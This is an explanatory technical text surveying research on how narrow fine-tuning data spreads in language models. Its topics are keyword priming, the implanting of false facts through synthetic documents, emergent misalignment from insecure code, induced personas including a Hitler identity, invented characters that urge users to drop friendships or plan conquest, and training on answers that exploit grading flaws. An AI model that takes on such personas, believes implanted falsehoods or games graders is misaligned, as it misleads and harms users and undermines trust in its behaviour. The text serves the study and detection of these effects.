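$$S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt}_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{prompt}_j)}$$

The memorization score is the same ratio for the training text itself, up to the point where the keyword comes:

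$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{training context})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{training context})}$$

A score of 1 means no change. A useful update has a high memorization score and a priming score near 1.

An average of probability ratios can mislead because prompts where the word was initially rare can dominate it. Suppose training raises the probability of "vermilion" from 0.00001 to 0.001 on one prompt and from 0.1 to 0.2 on another. The ratios are 100 and 2, and their mean is 51, nearly all of it from the first prompt. But in a thousand samples from each prompt, "vermilion" would appear about one extra time on the first and a hundred extra times on the second. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios helps a little, giving a typical ratio of about 14, but the rare case still dominates. Reporting the change in probability alongside the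 ratio is safer. As a similar check, Sun and colleagues sampled the next ten tokens and counted how often the keyword appeared, and the same pattern held.

### Keyword probability as a predictor

The researchers took eight measurements of each text before training, including its length, its readability, the model's loss on the whole text and the keyword's probability in its context. They correlated each measurement with the logarithm of the priming score. The keyword's probability was the most reliable predictor. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in two sizes of PaLM 2, in FLAN (a version of PaLM 2 tuned to follow instructions), in Gemma 2B and in Llama 7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the threshold is worth checking on a newer model before relying on it.

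The relationship also holds among the 110 texts for a single keyword, so it is not just a product of how the priming score is calculated. Across keywords, the score could favor rare words because they start from a low probability on every prompt, which leaves more room for a large ratio. But texts for the same keyword share the same test prompts and original model, so the denominators in their priming scores are identical, and only the training text can explain the differences.

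It is still unclear why surprising words spread further. One reason may be that their scores must rise more during training. To reach a probability of 0.9, a word that starts at 0.1 needs its score to rise by about 4.4 relative to the alternatives, a word at 0.001 by 9.1 and a word at 0.00001 by 13.7. If some of each rise carries over to other prompts, the most surprising word will prime the most. The size of the first training step cannot be the reason, because the gap between prediction and target is almost the same for a word at 0.001 as for a word at 0.00001.

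That account predicts that priming will increase as memorization increases. Over the first five updates, this happened in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. Architecture does not explain the difference, because FLAN has the same architecture as PaLM 2, but its correlation between memorization and priming also differed significantly from PaLM 2's. Sun and colleagues say they do not understand the mechanism.

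A later study of forgetting suggests one possibility, though it did not set out to explain priming. In the simplified memory model of *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, the vector for each fact has a part that it shares with all other facts and a part of its own. Training on new facts moves the stored representation $h$ of an old fact at a rate of roughly

$$\dot{h} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

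where $\alpha$ is the strength of the shared part and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error on the new facts. This is the joint shift of old facts mentioned earlier, and it moves them towards the new answers. It happens only if the new answers are concentrated in one part of the vocabulary, since otherwise the errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. Repeating a text that ends in "vermilion" is about as concentrated as training data can be. If the same mechanism causes priming, adding texts in which other things have other colours should weaken it. Sun and colleagues trained on two Outlandish texts at once and found as much priming as with one, but the two always came from different themes, so the experiment does not test this idea.

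Priming was much weaker on prompts from other themes. It also behaved differently when the researchers put the text in the prompt instead of training the model on it. They presented the text as a strange but true story, invited the model to draw strange consequences from it, and then added the test prompt. Even with that invitation, a keyword's probability predicted its priming much less well than it did after training, although some of the relationship remained for a few keywords, such as "electrician". Someone who needs a model to use a surprising fact in only one conversation may therefore avoid a side effect of training by putting the fact in the prompt.

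### Two ways to reduce priming

The first remedy changes the text. Sun and colleagues call it the stepping-stone method:

1. Measure the keyword's probability in its context and pick out the texts where it is very low.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the text with the same facts but less tersely, leading up to the keyword with explanations.
3. Have it use a closely related word first, and place the keyword once, at the end.
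4. Train with the rewritten text, then check that the model has still learned the original.

One Outlandish text reports a claim that ripe bananas are vermilion. The rewrite first calls the banana bright red-orange, then gives vermilion as the more accurate name. By the time the model reaches "vermilion", the word is no longer very unlikely.

The researchers tested stepping stones on the four texts per keyword that had caused the most priming, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma and Llama, while memorization stayed intact. Texts chosen for extreme scores tend to score lower when measured again, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because simple rewrites and added consequences reduced priming less than stepping stones did. A more serious worry is that the score covers only the keyword. The surprise has moved to an intermediate word,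 "red-orange", and a model that now calls polluted water red-orange would get a good score, so anyone using this method should track the intermediate words too.

The second remedy changes the weights, and the researchers found it by accident. Other work had shown that a small share of the largest weight changes is enough to preserve what a model has learned. Keeping only the largest 15% did preserve memorization, but it preserved priming as well. Keeping a slice of smaller changes instead reduced priming. They therefore tried discarding the largest changes and keeping everything else:

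$$\omega_{\text{new}} = \omega_{\text{old}} + \Delta\omega \cdot m$$

Here $\omega_{\text{old}}$ is a group of weights before the 20 updates on the text, $\Delta\omega$ is the change in each weight, and $m$ is a mask that is 0 for the largest 8% of changes and 1 for the rest. In a group of 100 weights, the eight that changed most return to their old values and the other 92 keep their new ones. The procedure runs once, after training, and requires only a saved copy of the earlier weights.

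Discarding the largest changes reduced median priming by 96% in PaLM 2, about 70% in Gemma and about 50% in Llama. Memorization was largely intact, and PaLM 2 predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Discarding only the largest 4% reduced priming mildly. Nobody has explained why removing the largest changes reduces priming so much while affecting memorization so little. The experiments inserted one text at a time. With a dataset of several thousand examples, the largest changes may contain much of what the developer wanted the model to learn, so it would be wise to repeat the task's own tests after discarding them.

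### Whether a fact reaches its consequences

Some spread is desirable. For example, a model that has learned that a company moved to Lisbon should also give the right time zone for its office. The priming score does not distinguish this from the unwanted spread in the vermilion example, because none of its prompts test facts that follow from the training text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts one at a time. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as established. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then gave the trained models tasks that didn't mention the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally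 answered in line with the false fact, except when it contradicted basic knowledge, as with a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the fact, but much worse on questions about its consequences. A developer who tests only direct recall would not notice the difference.

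The same training also made the model bring up the subjects of these facts where they were irrelevant. In one case, the model learned the false claim that a drug called Relyvrio had excellent trial results and unanimous approval. In an example from the paper, it then mentioned Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The researchers counted every mention of the drug, whether or not the model repeated the claim, so this test measures association with the drug separately from belief in the claim.

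They could reduce the irrelevant mentions without losing much of the belief. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages helped, but starting each training document with a short tag and leaving the tag out of the loss helped more. The model then learns to bring up the subject after the tag, which users never type. A penalty for changing the model's word probabilities worked best against forgetting for Marek and colleagues, but it was less effective here than the tag. Some excess mentions remained in every version, but the experiment shows that a model can learn to use a fact where it is relevant without mentioning it as often where it is not.

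With smaller datasets, facts often fail to reach their consequences at all. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, took 126 facts about events of 2024 and presented them in four training formats. They then asked direct questions, which reworded the fact, and generic ones, which required the model to apply it. Averaged over the five models for which the paper lists results, the shares of correct answers were:

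| Training format | Direct questions | Generic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 53% | 24% |
| Filling in blanks | 34% | 15% |
| Conversion to structured data (JSON) | 20% | 16% |
| Translation from French | 16% | 12% |

(The paper's abstract gives a lower average, 48%, for direct questions after question-and-answer training.) Most of the untrained models scored between 5% and 10%, so the models learned little of a fact by translating it. Jan and colleagues conclude that models store knowledge more deeply when the training task requires comprehension. A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that the tests were also questions, so the models trained on questions and answers had already practised the test format. The drop from 53% to 24% is harder to explain this way, because both figures come from the same trained models.

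A model can fail to infer something its training data implies and show something like priming in the same answer. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, so the model never had to predict the name from the description. When it had to choose the name that matched a description from four options, it was right almost 0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It consistently preferred names that had ended other training sentences, regardless of the description. The original model answered nearly every question correctly when given the whole dataset in its prompt. The researchers then had a model write out reversals and other inferences from the data and added them to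 the training set, which raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy to a similar level.

Useful and useless spread may have the same cause. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (*Generalization or Hallucination?*, 2025) trained five models on invented people. The data included one fact about everyone, such as their home city, and a second fact about only a fifth of them, such as their language. The models then had to supply the second fact for the rest. One dataset used real pairs, such as Paris and French, while four others used arbitrary ones, such as countries paired with programming languages or professions with colours. The score was the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the top.

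With real pairs, every model scored between 0 and 0.13. With arbitrary pairs, the scores were usually worse but still low, such as 0.77 for Llama 3 8B on countries and programming languages. A model that guessed at random would average 4.5, and one that had learned only to name a programming language, without knowing which, would average 2. The models scored below 2 in 17 of the 20 tests with arbitrary pairs, so they had usually learned something about the particular link. Calling this hallucination is a little harsh, because the models extended a pattern that was in their training data, which was not the case with vermilion water. But a coincidence in a small dataset, such as every customer from one town having the same complaint, can become a rule that the model applies to new people.

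Models also extend new associations to other members of a category that the training data never names. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and taught models the animals for some places, without mentioning continents. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris would often give "crab" for Munich too. This generalization varied widely across the 70 relations they tested, and it depended more on how the original model encoded the category than on whether it could state the facts.

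False facts can damage true ones nearby as well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, linked 432,562 facts from Wikipedia into a network, in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They trained models on false replacements, such as Lyon as the capital of France, and tested facts up to five links away. For each distance $d$ they calculated a flip rate:

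$$FR_d = \frac{F_d}{C_d}$$

$C_d$ is the number of facts that the model got right before training, and $F_d$ is how many of those it got wrong afterwards. Across about 139,000 pairs of a changed fact and a tested one, some 36% of the tested facts flipped from right to wrong. Facts whose names closely resembled the changed one flipped 64% of the time, but they made up less than 1% of the pairs, so similar names explain few of the flips. Facts about things that many other facts mention were more likely to flip than facts about obscure things. The rate is biased because it includes only answers that were right at first. A lucky guess that later turns wrong can count as damage, but a wrong answer that becomes right never counts as a gain. A control model trained on true facts would show how much of the 36% comes from this bias.

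### Building a probe set

To find out which kind of spread has happened, a developer needs prompts of several kinds for each new fact. For the passage about joy, they might look like this:

| Kind of prompt | Example | Wanted change in "vermilion" |
|---|---|---|
| The fact, reworded | "People usually associate joy with the colour" | Rise |
| Logically implied | "To give the room a joyful feel, she painted the walls" | Rise |
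| Same theme | "The colour of polluted water is" | None |
| Other theme | "My sister works as a" | None |

If only the first row rises, the model has memorized the fact but cannot use it. If the first two rise and the others stay flat, it has learned what the developer wanted. If the same-theme prompts rise as much as the implied ones, the model has mostly learned to say "vermilion" whenever a prompt calls for a colour, and its correct answers in the second row are not evidence of understanding.

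Researchers should write the prompts before training, so that the results cannot influence the choice. With twenty or thirty prompts of each kind, one odd prompt won't change the average much. The same-theme prompts should not have the keyword as a reasonable answer. A sunset can be vermilion, for example, so a prompt about sunsets doesn't belong in the third row. Researchers may also want to add a few reversed prompts, such as "Vermilion is the colour people associate with", and track the word "joy".

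Wording can distort the comparison. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that learning new facts caused more errors on tasks whose wording resembled the training task. If the implied prompts contain phrases from the training text and the same-theme prompts don't, the implied group may rise more for that reason alone. Both groups should therefore share about the same number of words with the training text.

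For each prompt, the developer records the keyword's probability in the original model, the fine-tuned model and a control. A good control is a model trained on the same passage with an expected word, such as "yellow", in place of "vermilion". Tracking a rival word, such as "turquoise", also helps. If the probabilities of "turquoise" and "vermilion" both rise on the polluted-water prompt, the model has become less certain about colours in general, and the training text has not created a specific link.

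Some damage will not involve the keyword. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models trained to give false answers on one subject also made up more answers on unrelated tasks. A probe set that tracks only "vermilion" would miss these errors. Zhang and colleagues included 50 unrelated factual questions in their tests to detect general damage. A similar list, scored as right or wrong, takes little extra work.

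## Testing whether narrow data changed the model's persona and assumed period

A probe set works when the developer knows roughly which words to track. A new persona can change answers on almost any subject without favouring any particular word, so developers need broader questions to detect it. The best-known example of such a persona change comes from the model trained on archaic bird names.

### Bird names and city names

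In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples for three epochs, using LoRA. In each example, the user asks for a bird species and the model replies with a nineteenth-century name that is no longer used, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that the names come from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838).

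When asked how many states the US has, the trained model said 38. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. These answers do not fit a single date, because the US had 38 states from 1876 to 1889, when the telegraph was already more than thirty years old. Betley and colleagues allow for this inconsistency by defining a 19th-century persona as any set of characters and behaviours that share the assumption that it is the 19th century.

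Their second dataset uses the German names of cities that were once in Germany and are now in Poland or Czechia. A model trained on it behaved as if it were in the Germany of the 1920s to 1940s. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) replicated the effect in the open model Qwen3-14B. The training data in that replication paired numbers with cities, such as 91 with Danzig (now Gdańsk), and contained no nationalist text, yet the model expressed German nationalism unprompted and brought up the imperial and Nazi periods.

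Testing whether a model assumes that it is the 1930s requires questions whose correct answer depends on the date, such as who the current head of government is. A model that answers with a politician of the 1930s has changed its assumed period. Frequent mentions of the Nazi period in the past tense show only that the model now brings up that topic more often, like the model that kept mentioning the drug Relyvrio.

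The bird-name effect is much weaker in small open models. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it on the archaic names, then asked them ten general questions. After training on 600 examples, a model judge found signs of a 19th-century persona in at most 10% of the answers. More data of the same kind did not strengthen the persona, and after training on 5,000 examples the judge found signs of it in at most 4.9% of the answers.

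A model's assumed date can also shift by accident in commercial development. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about dates. They traced much of the confusion to the teacher model that had written the answers in its fine-tuning data. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the confusion, but dropping the prompts did not. A developer who trains on answers from an older model should therefore check what date the new model assumes, even if no training example mentions a date.

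### Emergent misalignment

The persona explanation also covers emergent misalignment. The 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment* introduced the term for the insecure-code result, but researchers now use it for any broadly harmful or hostile behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data.

OpenAI later found emergent misalignment in models trained on wrong answers in any one of many narrow subjects. Training on correct answers did not cause it, so narrow data alone is not enough. The effect tends to be stronger in larger models, and training on insecure code causes almost none of it in GPT-4o-mini. Betley and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as one case of "weird generalization", their term for broad and surprising changes in behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow data. They also showed that such changes can appear only when a prompt has a particular feature, so that ordinary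 tests miss them.

### Why a broad persona might fit the data best

Betley and colleagues explain the bird-name result by comparing three descriptions of the trained model. The model could still be a modern assistant, have a 19th-century persona in general, or have that persona only when someone asks about birds.

The training data quickly rules out the modern assistant. Suppose a modern assistant would give a particular archaic name with a probability of 0.01, and a 19th-century speaker with a probability of 0.3. Each example then favours the 19th-century speaker by a factor of 30, and 208 independent examples favour it by a factor of about $10^{307}$. But the data cannot separate a general persona from one limited to birds, because both give the same answers to every training prompt. Bayes' rule shows what decides between them:

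$$\frac{P(\text{general} \mid D)}{P(\text{birds only} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{general})}{P(D \mid \text{birds only})} \times \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{birds only})}$$

$D$ is the training data. The first ratio on the right is about 1, so the result depends on the second, which measures how readily the model would adopt each description before it saw the data. GPT-4.1 has read many texts by 19th-century speakers, but presumably none by people who sound 19th-century only when naming birds. A small change in the weights may therefore be enough to produce the general persona more easily than the narrow one, especially when training lasts only three epochs on 208 examples. Betley and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on malicious medical advice, in which models needed larger weight changes to become harmful only in medicine than to become harmful in general. They did not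 run that test on the bird names, and they describe their explanation as speculative and made after the fact.

The account predicts that the persona should appear only in answers about birds if the training data also includes modern answers to other questions, because the first ratio is then no longer 1. Suppose the answer "50 states" has a probability of 0.9 under the birds-only description and 0.1 under the general one. Ten such examples would favour the birds-only description by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

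Clarke and colleagues tested something close to this by adding modern bird names, such as "Sharp-shinned Hawk", to the archaic ones. A small detail of the prompt distinguished the two groups. The persona became confined to prompts with the detail that accompanied the archaic names, where it was far stronger than before. With 20,000 modern examples added, the share of 19th-century answers to such prompts rose to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in Gemma, while the share on other prompts stayed low.

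Their explanation is that a model trained only on archaic names can learn to use them just for naming birds, without changing the rest of its behaviour. When the training data also includes modern names, the same task has different answers, so the task alone can't account for the archaic names. The model then learns to associate them with the detail in the prompt, which can occur in a question about anything. Someone who adds ordinary examples as a precaution should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble each part of the training data.

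### Behavioural couplings

Nobody knows exactly what GPT-4.1's training data said about the 19th century, so the bird-name experiment cannot show that the persona came from that data. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, avoided this problem by inventing characters. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The researchers generated 1,000 documents about Ducky, including encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B to predict the mixture. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the duck style.

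The models began urging users to let their friendships drift away. Results were similar for two other invented characters. Across the three characters and two models, the habit missing from the fine-tuning data appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to elicit it. It appeared in no answers after training on the documents alone, and fine-tuning alone did not produce it. Hahm and colleagues call such a link between two behaviours a behavioural coupling.

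The link depended on which habit the fine-tuning taught. Another character, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Fine-tuning Qwen on an interest in quantum mechanics made it announce plans for conquest, but fine-tuning it on an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence seldom did. For all three characters, the character's second habit appeared in 49% to 93% of Qwen's answers after training on the character's first habit, and in at most 10% after training on a similar habit.

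Couplings can also form a chain. When a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, fine-tuning on the duck style made the model recommend whisky in 64% of answers. No document mentioned both the duck style and whisky, so a developer who searched the data for documents linking the two would find none.

These results show that fine-tuning on one trait can bring out another that the model knows only from descriptions of a character. They are weaker evidence that models form such links as readily from ordinary text, because the instructions for generating the documents stated some of the links explicitly. For a character that loves owls and acacia trees, the instructions specified that anyone whose favourite animal is not the owl has no particular favourite tree. A model trained to prefer cats may have shown no preference for acacias partly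 because its documents included this rule. Ordinary books contain no such statement about people who say "Swallow-tailed Hawk". The published error bars reflect repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training, so another training run could give a different rate.

### Personas from a prompt alone

The second habit also appeared without fine-tuning. When Hahm and colleagues instructed models that had been given the documents to show the first habit, the second appeared in 45% to 56% of answers. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues used neither special documents nor fine-tuning. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt with questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, each harmless by itself, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. With about six of these facts, the model identified itself as Hitler in half of its answers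 to questions about its name and family.

The change was abrupt. Berczi and colleagues explain this by treating each fact as evidence that adds to the log-odds of the persona. In the simplest version, every fact adds the same amount $b$ to a starting value $a$, and the probability of the persona after $k$ facts is

$$P(k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bk)}}$$

If $a$ is −6 and $b$ is 1, the probability is 0.2% with no facts in the prompt, 5% with three, 50% with six and 95% with nine. Someone who tested only prompts with up to three facts would see little sign of the large increase at six and nine facts.

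The method failed, however, with bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes. Even 90 examples in the prompt left the persona essentially unchanged, although fine-tuning on the same kinds of data had changed GPT-4.1. Berczi and colleagues suggest that a prompt works only if the examples point to a character the model knows well. If so, a developer cannot screen a dataset by putting it in a prompt and checking for a persona, because a dataset like the bird names would pass.

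Prompted and fine-tuned personas may also differ in how much they are role-play. When a reader of the post tried a similar experiment, Llama sometimes remarked that the user seemed to be assembling someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same thing and that prompted personas are largely role-play. Early experiments suggested to them that fine-tuned personas are less so. Fine-tuned personas also became harder to counteract as training continued. In a GPT-4.1 model trained on the Hitler facts, adding ordinary assistant answers to the prompt undid 68% of the loss in alignment after two epochs but only 14% after five.

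Asking a model who it is tests only a small part of a persona, because a model can name a character correctly while failing other questions about the character. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave similar lists of facts to successive published training snapshots, or checkpoints, of the open model OLMo 3. Once the 32-billion-parameter model had trained on two trillion tokens, it named Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

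### Does the whole model change character?

If a fine-tuned model had simply become evil, it should be about equally evil on every subject. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it was not. They started with 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots. For each one, they measured how far the original model's activations lay from the average for the fine-tuning data, then had a judge score the fine-tuned model's answer for evil. Prompts closer to the training data got worse answers. The researchers compared this pattern with that of unmodified models that they had instructed to be evil or shown eight evil answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil, where −1 would mean that evil always fell as distance grew:

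| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Olmo-3.1-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | +0.69 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.77 | +0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. The figures are evidence against a complete switch of character. But in Olmo, the instruction produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning, so the pattern does not reliably distinguish the two. A persona that grows stronger when a prompt resembles the training data would also produce the correlations in the first row. Such a persona fits Betley and colleagues' loose definition, although that looseness makes their explanation harder to refute.

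Other experiments show traits carrying across subjects. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to flatter users or to invent facts in one domain did the same when asked about health, careers and car maintenance. An evil character carried over less strongly. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how closely behaviour inside and outside the training subject is related. They trained five models on unsafe or flattering advice with many different settings, and found that the two rates followed roughly a straight line:

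$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{outside}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{inside}})$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that show the persona, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is −1 and $\beta$ is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions will give them to about 16% of home repair questions. If the share for medical questions rises to 84%, the share for home repair questions rises to about 34%.

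If the model had learned a rule limited to medicine, its answers on home repairs would not have changed, however strongly it learned the rule. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore seems to favour the broader change, but models can learn more narrowly. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only a model's last three layers, unsafe advice spread less to other subjects for the same rate of unsafe advice on the training subject. This method did not reduce the spread of flattery. Neither result shows that the models have a character in any richer sense, because the shared activations that Li and colleagues measured could also make the rates inside and outside the training subject rise together.

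The line helps in judging remedies. A lower learning rate may cut the unsafe answers on home repairs from 34% to 16% only because the model has also learned less from the medical data. Before concluding that a setting prevents side effects, a developer should compare models that show the trained behaviour equally often. The line needs checking for each new model. When the researchers left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the median $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.94 for flattery but 0.67 for unsafe advice.

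### Effects of length, format and the starting model

Details that seem unrelated to a persona, such as answer length, can change the results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice caused emergent misalignment, and about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse it. The model then stayed aligned even when retrained on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again. They still reproduced the original misalignment, so their results mainly cast doubt on how easily it can be reversed.

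When Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples but kept their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into program code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. A dataset that has no effect in one format may therefore have an effect in another.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. Wen and colleagues trained successive OLMo 3 checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers, while others became slightly less likely to. The researchers averaged over four seeds, so chance differences in fine-tuning are an unlikely explanation. Earlier fine-tuning can also change the effect of later training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that training a model on one task without a system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, made the effects of later training with such a prompt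 spread more widely. This happened even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. Tests on an earlier version of a model are therefore weak evidence about the current one.

Developers can also use inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. If every bird question came with an instruction to answer like a Victorian naturalist, a modern assistant would give archaic names too, so the data would no longer favour a 19th-century persona. Betley and colleagues expect this to help with datasets like theirs, but developers have to know in advance which behaviour to ask for.

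The behaviour may also persist on prompts that resemble the training instruction. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded, with an instruction to exploit them. Under the same instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, about as many as before training. When ordinary answers made up 80% of the training data, this rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under a normal system prompt barely changed, so testing with only that prompt would have missed the increase.

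### A test procedure

To test a fine-tuned model for a new persona or assumed period:

1. Before training, write 20 or 30 questions outside the training subject and define what counts as a sign of the persona.
2. Fine-tune at least three copies of the original model on the dataset and three on a control, using the same set of seeds for both.
3. Ask the original and all six copies each question several times, with the same settings.
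4. Have a judge that does not know which model wrote each answer score it.
5. Report the share of answers that show the persona for every copy, with an interval.

The questions should have answers that differ between periods. They should include "What year is it?" as well as indirect questions, such as how many US states there are or what has been invented recently. Some prompts should also copy the wording or system prompt of the training data. The choice of questions can greatly change the measured effect. In Berczi and colleagues' main test, which used five questions, the Hitler facts lowered Llama's average alignment score from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell only from 91 to 74. A tester who chooses the questions after seeing some answers could get almost any figure in that range.

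A good control differs from the dataset only in the feature being tested. For the bird names, it could use the same requests with modern names of about the same length. For the German cities, it could use the current names of the same places, such as "Gdańsk" for "Danzig". If both models talk more about Central Europe but only the one trained on the old names gives a chancellor from the 1930s as the current one, the old names caused the change in assumed period.

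In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to score each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour being tested, such as a 19th-century persona. A second judge that had played no part in choosing the datasets then scored the answers again. This is a sensible precaution when researchers have adjusted the definition or the data to suit the first judge.

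Some answers will look like signs of a persona but have another cause. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a model trained on insecure code often replied with code to unrelated questions, and that 33% of its answers were incoherent. It also used additional judges to score how much each answer referred to the training topics. Mukherjee and colleagues discarded an evaluation if at least 25% of the answers were degenerate, for example nonsensical or highly repetitive. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes models that seemed misaligned after training on benign datasets. Manual checks showed that the usual method had counted several kinds of answer as misaligned even though they did not reflect a broad change.

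For a rate $\hat{p}$ based on $n$ independent answers, the Wilson interval, which Berczi and colleagues used for their identity questions, runs between

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. If 10 of 100 answers show the persona, the interval is 5.5% to 17.4%. If none do, it is 0% to 3.7%, so a hundred clean answers cannot rule out a persona that appears once in fifty.

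Repeated answers to one question are rarely independent. Suppose the 100 answers came from ten questions, and all ten answers showing the persona came from the question about US states. The model may then have learned only one odd fact. A bootstrap shows the uncertainty better. It draws ten questions at random from the ten, allowing repeats, recalculates the rate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results here would run from 0% to 30%, a much wider range than the Wilson interval.

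Ye and colleagues counted a behaviour as present only if its rate after training exceeded the upper end of the original model's 95% bootstrap interval. This is a reasonable first screen, but it doesn't account for uncertainty in the fine-tuned model's rate, and a developer who screens many behaviours will get some false alarms. A bootstrap interval for either model's rate also doesn't account for differences between training runs. If the three bird-name copies score 9%, 12% and 30% and the three controls score 0%, 1% and 1%, the persona is probably real but its strength is uncertain, so all six figures belong in the results.

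## Testing for shifts in preferences and political views

Unlike questions that test which period a model assumes, such as how many US states there are, questions about opinions have no correct answers. Researchers instead measure how far a model's answers move and in which direction. The direction matters because fine-tuning on opinions about one subject can change a model's opinions on others, even when people see no link between the subjects.

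### Israeli dishes and pro-Israel answers

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name only Israeli foods when a user asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. The researchers think the persona explanation for the bird-name results applies here too.

A sparse autoencoder showed that features related to Israel in general became more active after this training, but features related to Israeli food did not. This is surprising for a dataset about food, but it fits the political answers, because a general Israel feature can also be active when a question concerns borders or elections. The increase does not prove that these features cause the partisan answers.

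Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested causes more directly. They fine-tuned four open models on one political topic at a time, such as crime or immigration, making a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each model for each of six topics. Then they looked for neurons, the network's individual units, whose activations differed strongly between the two versions. About 4% of neurons differed this way on every topic. Copying the activations of these shared neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model moved its answers to the right on all topics, while copying the activations of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic. Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average, so most of the spread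 does not depend on changing them.

### Economics answers and views on crime

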